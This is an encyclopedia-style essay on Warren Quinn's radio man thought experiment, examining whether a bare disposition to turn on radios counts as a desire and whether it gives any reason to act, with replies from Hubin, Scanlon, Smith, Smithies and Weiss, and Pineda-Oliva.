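# Quinn's radio man: is a bare drive a desire or only a disposition?

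## The man who turns on radios

The radio man is a thought experiment in moral philosophy and the philosophy of action. The American philosopher Warren Quinn devised it for his essay *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993). The man tends to turn on any radio he sees is off, though he has no wish to hear anything. Philosophers have since used the case to test a popular account of desire, on which wanting something is being disposed to bring it about. This account seems to imply that the man wants radios to be on. *Defending the motivational theory of desire* (Pineda-Oliva 2021) defends the account and calls it the default position in philosophy. Philosophers disagree about whether the man does want radios to be on, and about whether he has any reason to turn them on.

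Quinn died in September 1991, and the moral philosopher Philippa Foot edited his papers as *Morality and Action* (1994), which philosophers usually cite as 1993. His best-known essays are about abortion, punishment and the difference between killing someone and letting someone die. The radio man appears in the book's last essay, which is more abstract. It begins with an old dispute over whether moral thought consists fundamentally of beliefs, which can be true or false, or of attitudes such as feelings, desires and preferences, which cannot.

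Many of these attitudes are *pro-attitudes*, which are states of being for something, such as wanting it, approving of it or intending it. A resident who favours a new bus route has a pro-attitude towards it even if she never writes to the council. Quinn distrusted the view that the main function of such attitudes is to dispose a person to act. The radio man has a state with exactly that function, and nothing else accompanies it.

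### Quinn's description

Quinn supposes that he is in a "strange functional state" in which, when he sees that a radio near him is off, he tries, "all other things being equal", to get it turned on. He does not do this in order to hear music, news or anything else. He adds that "this is all there is to the state".

A *disposition* is a standing tendency to do something when certain conditions hold. Pineda-Oliva, for example, has paced up and down whenever he answers the phone since childhood, and he has this disposition even when nobody is calling. A *functional state* is defined by what causes it and what it causes, regardless of what it is made of or how it feels. *Desires, Motives, and Reasons* (Copp and Sobel 2002) sketches a kind of theory on which wanting coffee ice cream is a functional state, namely whatever state leads a person to look for it, plan how to get some, notice it in shops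 and eat it. The radio man's state is much simpler. Seeing a silent radio triggers it, and he then tries to turn the radio on.

Quinn also calls the state "basic rather than instrumental". In *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, Smithies and Weiss give the example of someone who takes cod liver oil for aching joints. This person has an instrumental desire for the oil and a basic desire to be rid of the pain. The radio man is set on turning on radios as the patient is set on ending the pain, not as a means to anything else. We therefore can't make sense of him in the easy way, by finding out what he wants the radios for.

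In Quinn's description, the man tries *to get the radio turned on*, so his goal is for the radio to be on, and reaching for the knob is only the usual means. If the knob had come off, he would presumably look for pliers. He tries to turn radios on only when other things are equal, so whatever else he cares about can override the disposition. In Smithies and Weiss's version, the man will walk into a room because he believes there are radios in it, but not if he believes someone has wired them with explosives. They take him to be acting intentionally.

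The walk into the next room goes a little beyond Quinn's wording, which covers only radios that the man can see. The addition matters because a man who goes looking for radios looks more like someone who wants them on than a man who turns on only the ones he happens to pass. Smithies and Weiss also assume that he has no tendency to feel good about turning radios on. Quinn does not say this outright, but they infer it from his remark that there is nothing more to the state. The inference seems fair, though by the same reasoning the man feels no dread or disgust either.

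### Urges, chips and reflexes

Many readers probably know the radio man from retellings, which differ from Quinn's original in ways that affect whether the man seems to have a desire. T. M. Scanlon bases his account of desire in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) partly on the example, and describes "a man who feels an urge to turn on every radio he sees". Scanlon thus gives the man a feeling where Quinn had described a state.

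In Graham Oddie's chapter of *The Nature of Desire* (edited by Lauria and Deonna, 2017), a malevolent demon has planted a chip in the man's brain, and whenever he believes that he can turn on a radio within reach, he does. Oddie drops Quinn's condition that other things be equal. In Pineda-Oliva's retelling of this version, the man acts compulsively and may tell anyone who asks that he detests turning on radios. In *On Desire 2018. Part 07* (2018), a blog post about Oddie's chapter, the man's hand goes out as if by habit, and he hopes that there will be no radio nearby.

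So a reader may be picturing a reflex, a felt urge, a compulsion or a plain disposition, and these are different things.

Copp and Sobel give the most vivid description of the man's behavior as a reflex. When he passes a radio, his arm shoots out, his fingers close on the knob and his wrist turns clockwise, much as some people's mouths water when they pass a hot-dog stand. People blink without any desire to blink, and Copp and Sobel think that even a defender of the default account could agree that this man has no desire to turn on radios. A reader who pictures a reflex will therefore conclude that the man has no such desire, and any theory of desire can accept that conclusion.

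Calling the man's state an urge makes it seem more like a desire. In ordinary speech, an urge to smoke is one way of wanting to smoke, and Copp and Sobel see no barrier to calling the urge in Scanlon's version a desire. But an urge may also bother a person until he gives in, and the point of giving in is then relief. A man who turned on radios for that relief would be doing it as a means, which would violate Quinn's stipulation that the state is basic.

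If the man acts from a compulsion that he detests and hopes to escape, he has a reason against turning on radios. This does not show that he has no reason for it or no desire to do it, because people can want what they wish they did not want. Pineda-Oliva gives the example of a drug addict who protests, while taking the drug, that she detests taking it. Smithies and Weiss make the separate point that something can feel inevitable without seeming at all attractive, as when a person feels an irresistible urge to vomit.

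In Quinn's own version, the man sees that a radio is off and, if nothing better is at stake, tries to turn it on. He does not twitch, feel nagged or struggle with himself. That makes him harder to imagine, and Copp and Sobel, who work from Scanlon's retelling, complain with some reason that the example is under-described. Still, this plain disposition challenges the default account of desire, because the man appears to meet its conditions for wanting something and has no spasm or inner conflict that could explain the oddity.

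### Whether he has a reason, and whether he has a desire

The case raises two questions. Does the man have any reason to turn on radios? And does he desire to turn them on?

The word "reason" has two relevant senses. An *explanatory reason* is whatever explains why someone acted, while a *normative reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of an action. If a father snaps at his children because he slept badly, the bad night explains the snapping but doesn't count in favour of it. The radio man's state explains why he turns on radios. The dispute is about whether anything counts in favour of his doing so.

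Philosophers also ask whether a state of mind *rationalizes* an action, meaning that it makes the action sensible from the agent's point of view and doesn't merely cause it. The term doesn't imply making excuses. In an example from Copp and Sobel, "I wanted to speak with him" rationalizes a phone call to a friend. "I had drunk too much coffee" might explain the same call without making it more sensible.

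Smithies and Weiss narrow the question about reasons in two further ways. First, they ask what it is rational for the man to do given what he knows, not what a better-informed adviser would tell him to do. They use Bernard Williams's example of a man who wants gin and has good grounds to think his glass contains it, when it actually contains petrol. It is rational for him to drink, though an adviser who knew about the petrol would tell him not to. Second, they ask whether the radio man has any reason at all to turn on radios, however weak. A reason that is outweighed is still a reason, so he could have one even if he has more useful things to do.

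Quinn answers no even on that undemanding reading. He cannot see how the state gives him "even a prima facie reason" to turn on a radio, including one he could turn on without giving anything up. The state may help explain causally why he turns on a particular radio, but in his view it does not make the act sensible.

Whether the man has a desire looks like a separate matter, since people seem able to want things that have no visible point. In 1963 Donald Davidson had already imagined a man with a yen to drink a can of paint, and before him G. E. M. Anscombe had imagined someone who wants a saucer of mud and cannot say what for. Such people are puzzling partly because of an old thesis, the *guise of the good*, which holds that whatever an agent wants or intentionally pursues appears good to the agent in some way. The thesis fits ordinary temptation well, since someone who takes a third slice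 of cake against her better judgement still sees something good in it, such as the icing.

The radio man sees nothing good in a radio's being on. *On Desire 2018. Part 07* compares him with a Radiowoman, who behaves just as he does but feels drawn to the prospect of the radio's being on and satisfied when she hears it. Anyone who accepts the guise of the good will say that only she has a desire. If Smithies and Weiss are right that the radio man acts intentionally, anyone who says this must also explain how he can do so without a desire.

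Some ten pages after introducing the case, Quinn himself writes that he has been careful not to ask whether the radio man's odd state is a basic desire, because he is "not at all sure of the answer". He feels sure, though, that the mere functional state cannot ground reasons for action, whether or not it is enough for desire.

Summaries of the case often say that Quinn answers no to both questions. Pineda-Oliva, for instance, quotes Quinn's description of the state and then says he concludes that such a disposition cannot be a desire. The mistake is easy to make because Quinn writes in the same pages as though desires ordinarily involve a positive evaluation, and adds that in some cases people would not speak of desire unless an appetite came with it. Copp and Sobel also report that his example has been very influential in persuading philosophers that desires contain an evaluative element.

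The mistake matters because a philosopher can accept one of the two answers and reject the other. Smithies and Weiss agree with Quinn that the man has no reason, but argue that he has no desire either. Pineda-Oliva thinks that he has a desire and, with it, a reason of at least the sort that rationalizes what he does. A philosopher could also grant him the desire and deny him the reason, and Quinn's own remarks leave room for that.

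## Why Quinn says the state gives no reason to act

Quinn left open whether the radio man has a desire, but he was sure that the man has no reason to turn on radios. He used this to argue against a popular theory that people act rationally when they serve their own pro-attitudes, whatever those are. Philosophers call the theory *neo-Humean*, after David Hume's remark that reason is the "slave of the passions". They add "neo-" because they disagree about whether Hume had any theory of reasons for action.

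In *Desires, Whims and Values* (2003), Hubin defends a theory of this kind and illustrates its structure with a vending machine. Someone wants to put money in the machine because she wants a candy bar, and she wants the candy bar because she wants to satisfy a craving. The chain stops at a basic desire. On the neo-Humean view, that desire may be immoral or imprudent but cannot be irrational in itself, and she has most reason to do whatever would best satisfy her basic desires.

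Quinn also targets a view about what basic desires are. His opponents count desires among what Quinn, in *Putting rationality in its place*, calls *noncognitive* attitudes, which cannot be true or false. On this view, wanting something is not believing it to be good. The obvious alternative is that a basic desire is a state whose function is to dispose a person to act. The role of practical reason is then to help her efficiently achieve the ends she is already disposed to pursue.

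In a companion essay, *Rationality and the Human Good*, Quinn considers how practical rationality might conflict with the moral virtues if it is understood in neo-Humean terms and treated as the most authoritative practical excellence. If a cruel man's attitudes are firm and consistent, the neo-Humean has to say that he acts rationally in serving them. The radio man case raises a more basic doubt about whether such attitudes give anyone a reason to do anything.

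Quinn's argument has five steps:

1. On the neo-Humean view, a basic pro-attitude is a functional state that disposes a person to act, and being in such a state gives the person a reason.
2. The radio man's state is a functional state of this kind.
3. It does not give him even a prima facie reason to turn on a radio.
4. So being in a functional state of this kind is not what gives people reasons.
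5. What makes an act sensible is the thought that it leads to something good or away from something bad.

The fourth step follows from the second and third, but the fifth does not follow from the fourth. If a disposition is not enough to give the man a reason to act, what is missing could be something other than a thought about what is good. Quinn proposes that the man needs the thought that "the direction in which I am psychologically pointed leads to something good".

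A neo-Humean could object to the second step by saying that the radio man's state is too simple to be a desire. As Copp and Sobel note, not just any set of dispositions amounts to a desire. But we can easily make the state more complex. Suppose the man also plans his walks to pass electrical shops, notices radios before anything else in a room, and saves up for batteries. These extra dispositions make him better at turning on radios. If he had no reason to turn them on before, it is hard to see how being better at it could give him one.

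### A very weak reason

Many neo-Humeans reject the third step. They say that the man does have a reason, but one so weak that people overlook it.

Hubin defends this sort of reply with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw". Mr White wishes on a magic paw for £200 to pay off his house, and he gets the money because an accident kills his son. Hubin thinks that if Mr White wanted, for its own sake, to own his house outright, he had some reason to make the wish, although his other reasons "swamped" it. It would be odd to tell a grieving father that there was something to be said for the wish, but the remark could still be true.

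Hubin says the same about the whims some people report to steer into oncoming traffic or step off a cliff. Critics say they can tell that such a whim gives no reason at all to act. Hubin compares them to passengers in a speeding boat who claim to know, just from the ride, that no weak second propeller is pushing the other way.

In *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), Mark Schroeder explains in more detail why people would wrongly think there is no reason in such cases. Suppose someone tells you that there is a reason for you to eat your car. This sounds plainly false. It sounds more acceptable once the speaker mentions that the car contains your recommended daily allowance of iron, and adds that this is a terrible reason. Schroeder argues that people normally mention only reasons that carry some weight, so a listener takes "there is a reason" to mean that there is a fairly good one, and denies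 it.

Smithies and Weiss accept part of this, even though they side with Quinn about the radio man. They think Davidson's man with a yen to drink paint has a reason to do so. On their view, "he has no reason" is strictly false, but it conveys the truth that he has no reason strong enough to act on.

The reply works less well for the radio man. Mr White's reason is hard to see because the death of a son outweighs it so heavily, and the reason provided by the iron in the car is heavily outweighed too. But Quinn says the man can turn on some of these radios without giving anything up, so even a weak reason ought to be noticeable. Schroeder's remedy of naming the reason doesn't help much either. Mentioning the iron makes that reason easier to recognise because people need iron, whereas all anyone can say for turning on a radio is that it would then be on.

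A neo-Humean may answer that the man does have a reason, and that with nothing else to do he might as well turn on the radio. An example of Hubin's seems to support this answer. Walking home in the rain from a formal occasion, a man has a whim to take off his shoes and socks, roll up his trousers and stomp through the puddles. Nothing counts against it, and Hubin thinks the whim gives him a reason without any more serious value such as *joie de vivre*. But most readers will imagine that puddle-stomping is fun. If the man expects no fun and feels no pull towards the puddles, and merely finds himself heading for them, the example becomes as strange as Quinn's.

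At this point the two sides report different intuitions. Shemmer (2013), in *Self-Governance, Reasons and Self-Determination*, says that Humeans have repeatedly rejected cases like Quinn's on this ground, and cites John Rawls, who saw nothing irrational in a life plan built around counting blades of grass. But counting grass is the only thing Rawls's man enjoys, so a philosopher could agree with Rawls about him and with Quinn about the radio man.

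Shemmer also discusses an argument from Jonathan Dancy and Derek Parfit that relies less on such examples. They argue that a desire cannot give someone a reason to keep it, and that a desire she has no reason to keep cannot give her a reason to act. Shemmer rejects the first claim but defends the second. Suppose a woman has a reason to climb a hill only because she wants to, and has no reason to keep wanting to. She could then rationally wish the desire away, and without it she would lose her reason to climb. But a person can't rationally wish away a reason when nothing else is at stake. So if her desire gives her a reason to climb, it must also give her a reason to keep the desire.

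This makes the weak-reason reply harder to defend. If the drive gives the radio man a reason to turn on radios, then by Shemmer's argument it also gives him some reason to refuse a free and harmless pill that would end the drive. But nothing in Quinn's description suggests that he would miss it, whereas a keen golfer who took a pill that ended her desire to play would lose something she cared about.

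A defender of the weak reason could object that an itch seems to give people a reason to scratch, even though anyone would be happy for it to vanish. But someone with an itch basically wants relief, which she gets whether she scratches or the itch vanishes, while the radio man is not after relief.

### Whims, values and endorsement

A neo-Humean can instead agree with Quinn that the radio man's state gives him no reason to act, but reject the first step of the argument. Perhaps only a special class of pro-attitudes gives reasons, and the man's state does not belong to it.

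Hubin takes the central claim of neo-Humeanism to be that reasons come from an agent's *conative* states, such as wanting, valuing or striving for something. It doesn't follow that every such state gives a reason. He even suggests that some whims are not desires at all. People often entertain a thought without believing it, and a person standing on a cliff may similarly try out the idea of wanting to jump.

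The cases that most persuade Hubin are *alien desires*, which people feel but do not regard as their own, such as an unwilling addict's craving or a puritanical preacher's lust. These desires can be strong and persistent. Hubin could say that they give reasons that other reasons far outweigh, but he thinks it more accurate to say that they give none.

One could get this result by saying that only an agent's *values* give reasons. On Hubin's admittedly rough description, values are conative states that are relatively lasting, stable on reflection, and central enough to explain the agent's other wants. This view would rule out the addict's craving and presumably the radio man's drive. But it would also rule out the whim about the puddles, and perhaps Hubin's brother-in-law's plan to play golf in every county in Illinois and every American state. Hubin thinks both give reasons.

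Hubin therefore prefers a view on which values also act as a filter, so that any positive conative state gives a reason unless it conflicts with the agent's values. On this view, the desire in the puddle example gives a reason, but the addict's craving doesn't. The radio man's drive also gives a reason if it is a conative state and turning on radios doesn't conflict with his values. So although Hubin separates values from other desires, Quinn's man still seems to have a reason on his preferred theory. A neo-Humean who wants to agree with Quinn would have to use the stricter theory and deny that the puddle desire gives a reason, or explain why the drive is not a conative state.

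Another proposal is that a desire gives a reason only if the agent *endorses* it. Harry Frankfurt, who did most to develop this idea, long understood endorsement as a second-order desire, a desire about one's own desires. On this view, a smoker endorses her craving if she wants it to move her. Shemmer uses Michael Bratman's version, in which a person endorses a desire by forming a policy of treating it as a source of reasons. The policy must not conflict with her other policies of this kind, and she must be prepared to follow it. She need not believe that the desire really gives her reasons, or have any prior reason to adopt the policy.

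Shemmer uses this version to answer Parfit, who thinks it obvious that a desire for future pain gives nobody a reason to keep that desire. Shemmer replies that most people have a standing policy of disregarding passing desires that would hurt them later. The desire would therefore give most people no reason of any kind, which could explain Parfit's intuition. But this would not show that the same is true of someone with different policies.

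On this view the radio man has no reason because he has not endorsed his drive. Suppose he endorses it by adopting a policy of taking silent radios into account when he plans his afternoons. The policy fits with his others, and he sticks to it. If the policy is only a disposition to give weight to the drive, he has just gained a second disposition. Quinn doubted that a person gets a reason from being "psychologically set up to head in a certain way", and the same doubt applies to a person who is set up to follow a policy. Gary Watson raised a similar difficulty for Frankfurt in 1975, asking why second-order desires should have any special authority if they are simply more desires.

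The best answer is that endorsement determines whether a desire is the agent's own. In Shemmer's account, an endorsed desire represents the agent's point of view, and she governs herself when she acts on it. Quinn does not say whether the man endorses his drive, resists it or has never thought about it. A Humean can therefore agree that the man has no reason to act on his drive and still hold that endorsed desires give reasons.

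This is a good reply to the argument as Quinn states it. It makes the final step look less secure, because a person can follow a policy without thinking that anything is good. The reply is less convincing when the policy is arbitrary. If a friend announced that he had adopted a policy of taking silent radios into account, we would still ask what he saw in it, and "nothing, but it is my policy" would not make his behavior much more sensible. The Humean can respond that explanations have to stop somewhere, and can ask why Quinn's stopping point, the thought that something is good, should be any better.

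### The thought that something is good

A thought may itself be a functional state. On a functionalist account, a woman believes that there is beer in the fridge if she is in a state that is typically caused by seeing the beer and that leads her to go to the fridge when she wants some. The belief that it is good for radios to be on would be the same general kind of state. Copp and Sobel interpret Scanlon as holding something similar about beliefs and intentions, which he describes as complicated sets of dispositions to think and react in certain ways. On their reading, even being rational is a cluster of dispositions, such as the disposition to form an intention after judging that there is enough reason for it.

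If having a thought is only a matter of having certain dispositions, then giving the radio man the thought Quinn says he lacks only gives him more dispositions. If some dispositions can make an act sensible, Quinn has not shown that the radio man's original one couldn't. If none can, adding the thought cannot make his act sensible either.

Quinn's wording suggests an answer. He objects to an attitude whose "salient function is to dispose an agent to act". He can accept that beliefs are functional states too, because what makes an action sensible is what the person believes. A man who takes an umbrella because he believes it is raining can give the rain as his reason, without mentioning his state of mind. If he turns on a radio because he thinks music will cheer up his mother, he can cite the good it will do her. The radio man can cite only the fact that he is disposed to turn on radios.

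His drive does have an object, namely that the radio be on, but this object includes nothing in the radio's favour. Smithies and Weiss make the related point about perception that someone can see that he is turning on a radio without thereby having any reason to do it.

This answer creates a problem for *noncognitivists about value*, who hold that to think something good is to be in a desire-like state rather than to have a belief that could be true. Allan Gibbard, for instance, has analysed such thoughts as the acceptance of norms. For a noncognitivist, a radio man who comes to think it good for radios to be on has acquired a second pro-attitude. If the first gave him no reason to act, the noncognitivist has to explain how the second could. Quinn would probably welcome this result, since he distrusts noncognitive accounts of moral thought, but it gives those who hold such accounts a good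 motive to reject his verdict about the radio man.

Noncognitivists can also reply that Quinn's example discredits only very simple pro-attitudes. Someone who accepts a norm applies it to other people as well as to herself, can defend it when challenged, and may give it up if it clashes with her other commitments. The radio man's drive involves none of this. The reply seems right but incomplete, because the noncognitivist still has to say which of these features makes an action sensible, and why. Defenders of endorsement have to answer much the same question.

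Smithies and Weiss criticise the last step of Quinn's argument. They agree that the man has no reason to turn on radios, but they do not think that this is because he lacks a belief about value. In their view, if he came to believe irrationally that turning on radios had some value, he would still have no reason to do it, because a belief can't support an action unless the believer has some basis for the belief. They note John Broome's point that the man would be required either to act on the belief or to give it up, and that this is different from having a reason to act.

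Favourable thoughts can also be much like urges. Scanlon describes a man who keeps looking eagerly at computer advertisements and takes each new feature as a reason to buy. Copp and Sobel point out that this man might call this a compulsive preoccupation and wish to be rid of it. If his thoughts are compulsive in that way, they do not obviously make buying a computer any more sensible.

A reason to act also doesn't seem to require a belief about value. Smithies and Weiss argue that a hungry animal has a reason to look for food even if it can't think of food as good. Hurley similarly argues in *Making sense of animals* that animals can have reasons for action in particular contexts without full conceptual abilities. Smithies and Weiss also cite Huckleberry Finn, whose sympathy for Jim gives him a good reason to help Jim escape from slavery, although he believes morality requires him to turn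 Jim in.

Quinn could reply that a "thought" need not be a full belief, and elsewhere he speaks of an "implicit positive evaluation". But the weaker the required thought is, the harder it is to distinguish from a feeling of attraction, and Smithies and Weiss think such feelings are what give people reasons to act.

### The reflective access constraint

Quinn gives no argument for the third step and relies on readers to share his verdict. Smithies and Weiss try to support the step with a general principle, the *reflective access constraint*. According to this principle, a person has a reason to do something only if it is epistemically rational for her to believe, on the basis of reflection, that she has a reason to do it. A belief is *epistemically rational* when the person's evidence supports it. The principle covers reasons for both belief and action, but only in the sense of "reason" that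 concerns what is rational given the person's own information.

Smithies and Weiss then imagine the radio man wondering why he is turning on the radio. He doesn't feel like listening to it, he doesn't enjoy turning it on, and nobody benefits. The fact that he keeps doing it doesn't count in favour of doing it. He concludes that he has no reason, and they think this is the only reasonable conclusion. It then follows from the reflective access constraint that he has no reason.

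Smithies and Weiss defend the principle with other cases to avoid assuming what they want to prove. Some people with damage to the visual parts of the brain have *blindsight*: they report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet guess quite accurately what is there. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a super-blindsighter, who reliably forms beliefs about that part of the field without having to guess. Suppose he finds himself believing that there is an X in front of him, although he sees nothing there and doesn't know how reliable he is. Smithies and Weiss think he has no reason for this belief because nothing he can find on reflection supports it.

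Philosophers who think a reliable process is enough to justify a belief will disagree. The comparison is also imperfect in a way that helps Quinn. The super-blindsighter can gain a reason to trust his beliefs by studying his record and learning that he is usually right, but the radio man would learn from his record only that he turns on a lot of radios, which gives him no reason to do so.

Smithies and Weiss also appeal to *akrasia*, which is acting or believing against one's own judgement. It seems irrational to do something while doubting that it is rational to do it. If people could have good reasons that they could not rationally believe they had, acting despite such doubt would sometimes be perfectly rational, a possibility the constraint rules out.

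A familiar objection is that the constraint leads to an infinite regress. If a woman has a reason to call her brother, she must also have a reason to believe that she has that reason, a reason to believe that she has the second reason, and so on. Smithies and Weiss accept the regress but think it harmless, because it is a regress of reasons, not beliefs. Anyone with a reason to believe that it is raining also has a reason to believe that it is raining or snowing, and endlessly many longer sentences of this sort, but she does not have to form all those beliefs.

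Another objection is that the constraint over-intellectualizes reasons, since many people act for good reasons that they could not put into words. Smithies and Weiss reply that evidence can support a belief that a person is unable to form on the basis of it. Sherlock Holmes and Dr Watson have the same evidence that Moriarty is the murderer, but only Holmes can work it out. This is a fair answer for people like Watson, who only lack skill, but it seems more strained for the hungry animal, which may lack the idea of a reason. Smithies and Weiss's argument against Quinn's last step requires the animal to have a reason, so they have to say that its hunger supports a belief that it could never form.

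They also consider people who believe a false theory of rationality. If someone could rationally believe such a theory, reflection might rationally lead her to deny reasons she really has. They reply that such a belief is always less than perfectly rational, even if nearly everyone falls short in this way.

Even if the principle is true, it is unclear how much it helps Quinn. Smithies and Weiss give two grounds for saying that the man's state fails the test. One is that he cannot know by reflection that he has the disposition and has to infer it from watching what he does. This is doubtful if he acts intentionally, as they assume, because people usually know what they are intentionally doing without watching themselves, a central point of G. E. M. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). As the radio man crosses the room, he presumably knows that he is going to turn on the radio.

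Their other ground is that being disposed to do something does not count at all in favour of doing it. This sounds right, but it is very close to what Quinn asked readers to accept in the first place. A neo-Humean who thinks that a basic drive gives a reason will say that the man could discover this by reflecting properly. The principle does have some force against Humeans who say that the man's reason is too faint for him to notice, since they now have to explain how he could rationally believe that he has it.

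Hubin can avoid even that, because he is talking about a different kind of reason. He is concerned with what a fully informed adviser would recommend, like the one who knows about the petrol in Williams's example. Hubin says that people need not be aware of all their reasons in this sense.

A neo-Humean could therefore accept the reflective access constraint and still say that a well-informed adviser would see a reason for the radio man to turn on radios. Such an adviser, knowing about the drive, would tell him there was a silent radio in the cupboard. It is hard to imagine anyone mentioning the radio unless they thought he would benefit from turning it on.

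## The theory on which the radio man does have a desire

A philosopher can agree with Quinn that the man has no reason to turn on radios and still say that he wants them on. The usual basis for this is the *action-based theory of desire*, which holds that to desire something is to be disposed to do what one believes will bring it about. Pineda-Oliva defends this default account under the name "motivational theory". Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, call it the main dogma about desire, because philosophers rely on it in many debates but rarely defend it in detail.

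The theory is attractive because people explain what someone does by saying what that person wants. Michael Smith, in *Scanlon on Desire and the Explanation of Action*, describes a standard story of action in which a desire is a disposition to behave in certain ways, and every action is explained by some such desire. Anyone who accepts this story and thinks the radio man is acting, rather than merely twitching, has to accept that he has a desire.

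### Repairing the definition

Anscombe wrote that the primitive sign of wanting is "trying to get". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Janet, who wants a yellow mango. She may crave one even when she has run out and can't face a trip to the shops, so it is better to say that she is disposed to get one than that she is trying to. On this simple version of the theory, a person desires something if she is disposed to act so as to bring it about. The radio man then wants radios to be on, and he wants this even when he is asleep.

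But a woman with a stutter is disposed to stutter, so on this theory she would count as wanting to. If the radio man has a desire only in the sense that she does, his case does not support the theory.

The standard repair adds a condition about beliefs. In 1984 Robert Stalnaker proposed that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and Smith has defended a similar view. The condition allows for mistakes. Williams's man who lifts a glass of petrol to his lips wants gin, and he would get gin if he were right about the glass. The stutterer no longer counts as wanting to stutter, since she isn't choosing sounds that she believes will make her stutter. Pineda-Oliva adds that perceptions and memories can take the place of beliefs, and he sees no reason why a dog couldn't meet the definition.

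On this belief-guided version, whether the radio man has a desire depends on how he behaves. If his arm shoots out whenever he passes a radio, he is like the stutterer and has no desire. If he tries the knob, then checks the plug, then goes out for batteries, his beliefs about radios are guiding him towards a result, so he has a desire. Quinn says the radio man tries to get the radio turned on, which sounds more like the second case.

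Oddie's version of the radio man, in Lauria and Deonna's book, is harder to classify. The man's belief that he can turn on a radio plays some part in what he does, but Oddie compares him to someone with social anxiety who blushes whenever she believes she has become the centre of attention. Her belief causes her to blush but doesn't guide her towards blushing as a goal. If the demon's chip works like that, Oddie's man has no desire according to the belief-guided version of the theory, so he isn't a counterexample to it.

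Dennis Stampe describes a harder case, in which a nervous tennis player believes that he will double-fault if he serves in a certain way, and this belief makes him serve that way. He is disposed to do what he believes will produce a double fault, but he doesn't want one. Similarly, a guest might be so afraid of switching on a radio and waking the baby that her hand jerks and she switches it on.

One reply is that the player isn't disposed to do *whatever* he believes will produce a double fault. If he came to believe that hitting the ball over the fence was a surer way to double-fault, he wouldn't start doing that. His belief makes one movement more likely, whereas a desire would make him switch to a better means. The radio man passes this test, provided he would look for pliers if the knob came off.

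Ruth Millikan and David Papineau avoid Stampe's problem in another way. On their variant, a desire is a state whose biological function is to produce actions, much as the function of a heart is to pump blood. A belief about double faults doesn't have the function of causing them, so the player's belief isn't a desire.

On this variant, whether the radio man has a desire depends on how his state arose. If it came from the same mental processes that produce other people's desires, it may share their function. If it came from a blow to the head, it may have no function, in which case he has no desire, even if he is clever at finding radios. Quinn doesn't say where the state came from.

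Some philosophers object to all these versions because they think desires aren't the only states that move people. A father may judge that he ought to go to a school meeting, and go, without any desire to be there. His judgement disposes him to do what he believes will get him to the meeting, so the theory seems to misclassify it as a desire. Defenders can answer that such a judgement moves people only in combination with a desire. Or they can say that a desire also requires something mere judgements lack, such as a disposition to feel pleasure.

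Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, defends a Humean theory of motivation on which a desire must both motivate and cause pleasure when its satisfaction comes to seem more likely. Anyone who adds this pleasure requirement can no longer say that the radio man has a desire if he takes no pleasure in the prospect of a radio being on.

The theory also has trouble with desires for things that no action could bring about, such as never having been born. Defenders can reply that these are wishes rather than desires. The objection doesn't affect the radio man, because he can turn on radios.

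### Smith's reply to Quinn

Smith (2012) argues in *Four Objections to the Standard Story of Action (and Four Replies)* that the radio man's state is a desire. Atheist Ethicist's blog post *Detailing the Dispositional Theory of Desire* (2018) quotes the central passage. Smith calls the state an urge and says that its effects depend on whether the man has stronger opposing dispositions and whether he believes that there are radios nearby that he can affect by moving his body. For example, if someone threatened to shoot him for turning on a radio, the urge would conflict with his desire to stay alive.

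The blogger replies that Smith has conceded Quinn's point. Suppose the man would leave a radio off for $1,000 but not for $10. Some amount in between would be just enough to get him to leave it off, and the blogger infers that he must place some value on turning on radios, which Quinn's man was not meant to do. But the amount may show only how strong his disposition is. A concertgoer can hold in a cough through a quiet passage, and could perhaps hold it in longer for $1,000, but she doesn't value coughing.

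The cough also counts against part of Smith's argument. People can suppress coughs and habits in response to threats and bribes too, so being suppressible in this way can't be what makes a state a desire. For 12 years, the blogger turned right on leaving work to reach the bus station. After the city opened a new station to the left and closed the old one, the blogger still sometimes turned right out of habit and walked some way before turning back. A threat from a gunman would have made the blogger take extra care to turn left.

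The blogger regards this as a real-life radio man case, with a disposition to act and even an intentional action but no desire. A defender of the belief-guided theory can agree that the blogger had no desire to turn right. If builders had blocked the pavement on that side, the blogger would presumably not have looked for another way round. A radio man who found a locked door between himself and a silent radio, by contrast, might well look for the key. Smith's argument therefore depends mainly on his point about beliefs.

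### Habits and intentions

Pineda-Oliva thinks the theory needs a further refinement to separate desires from habits. Psychologists describe habits as stimulus-driven, meaning that a specific stimulus always sets off the same sort of behavior. Pineda-Oliva's pacing on the phone is an example. His desire to visit Canada in August is much less rigid. It can affect what he does in many situations, and might lead him to compare air fares one day and ask for time off the next.

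Pineda-Oliva doesn't apply this contrast to the radio man, but it causes a difficulty for his defence. In Quinn's description, one kind of stimulus, the sight of a silent radio, sets off the man's behaviour, and in this respect his state is like the habit of pacing. His response to the stimulus is more like that of someone with a desire, if he will do whatever gets the radio on. His state would be more clearly a desire if he also thought about radios when he couldn't see any, or rang home to ask whether the one in the kitchen was on.

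Intentions also dispose people to act, but Pineda-Oliva distinguishes them from desires by the way they control behavior. A woman who intends to visit Canada forms more specific intentions as she goes along, and changes her plans if the airline cancels her flight. Because intentions control behavior in this way, he thinks nobody can hold incompatible ones at once, whereas everyone has incompatible desires. By this test the radio man's state is closer to a desire. He can be disposed to turn on the radio and also want the baby to stay asleep, and until he decides between them he doesn't intend either.

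It is less clear which of his states is the desire. Pineda-Oliva accepts the widely held principle that a desire typically ends when the person believes she has got what she wanted. A woman who wants to ask her boss for a raise stops wanting to once she has asked, though having asked may still seem good to her. He thinks this favours the action-based theory, because people aren't disposed to bring about what they believe is already so. The radio man fits the principle well, since he leaves a radio alone once it is on.

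But his general state continues after he turns on a radio. Pineda-Oliva says that someone who loves chocolate has a liking for it that gives her a new desire each time, rather than one lasting desire. By the same reasoning, the state Quinn describes would be a tendency to form a desire at the sight of a silent radio, not a desire itself. A defender could say instead that the man has a lasting desire for all the radios near him to be on, which he never finishes satisfying, just as nobody finishes satisfying a desire for a long and healthy life while still living it. On either account, he has a desire by the time he reaches for the knob.

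### Thin and thick versions of the man

Copp and Sobel argue that whether the radio man has a desire depends on how we fill in the rest of his behavior. If he has only a reflex, which they compare to blinking, he has no desire. If he also looks out for radios, thinks about turning them on, plans ways to do it, and objects when someone gets in his way, they think he does have a desire, even if he sees nothing good in a radio's being on.

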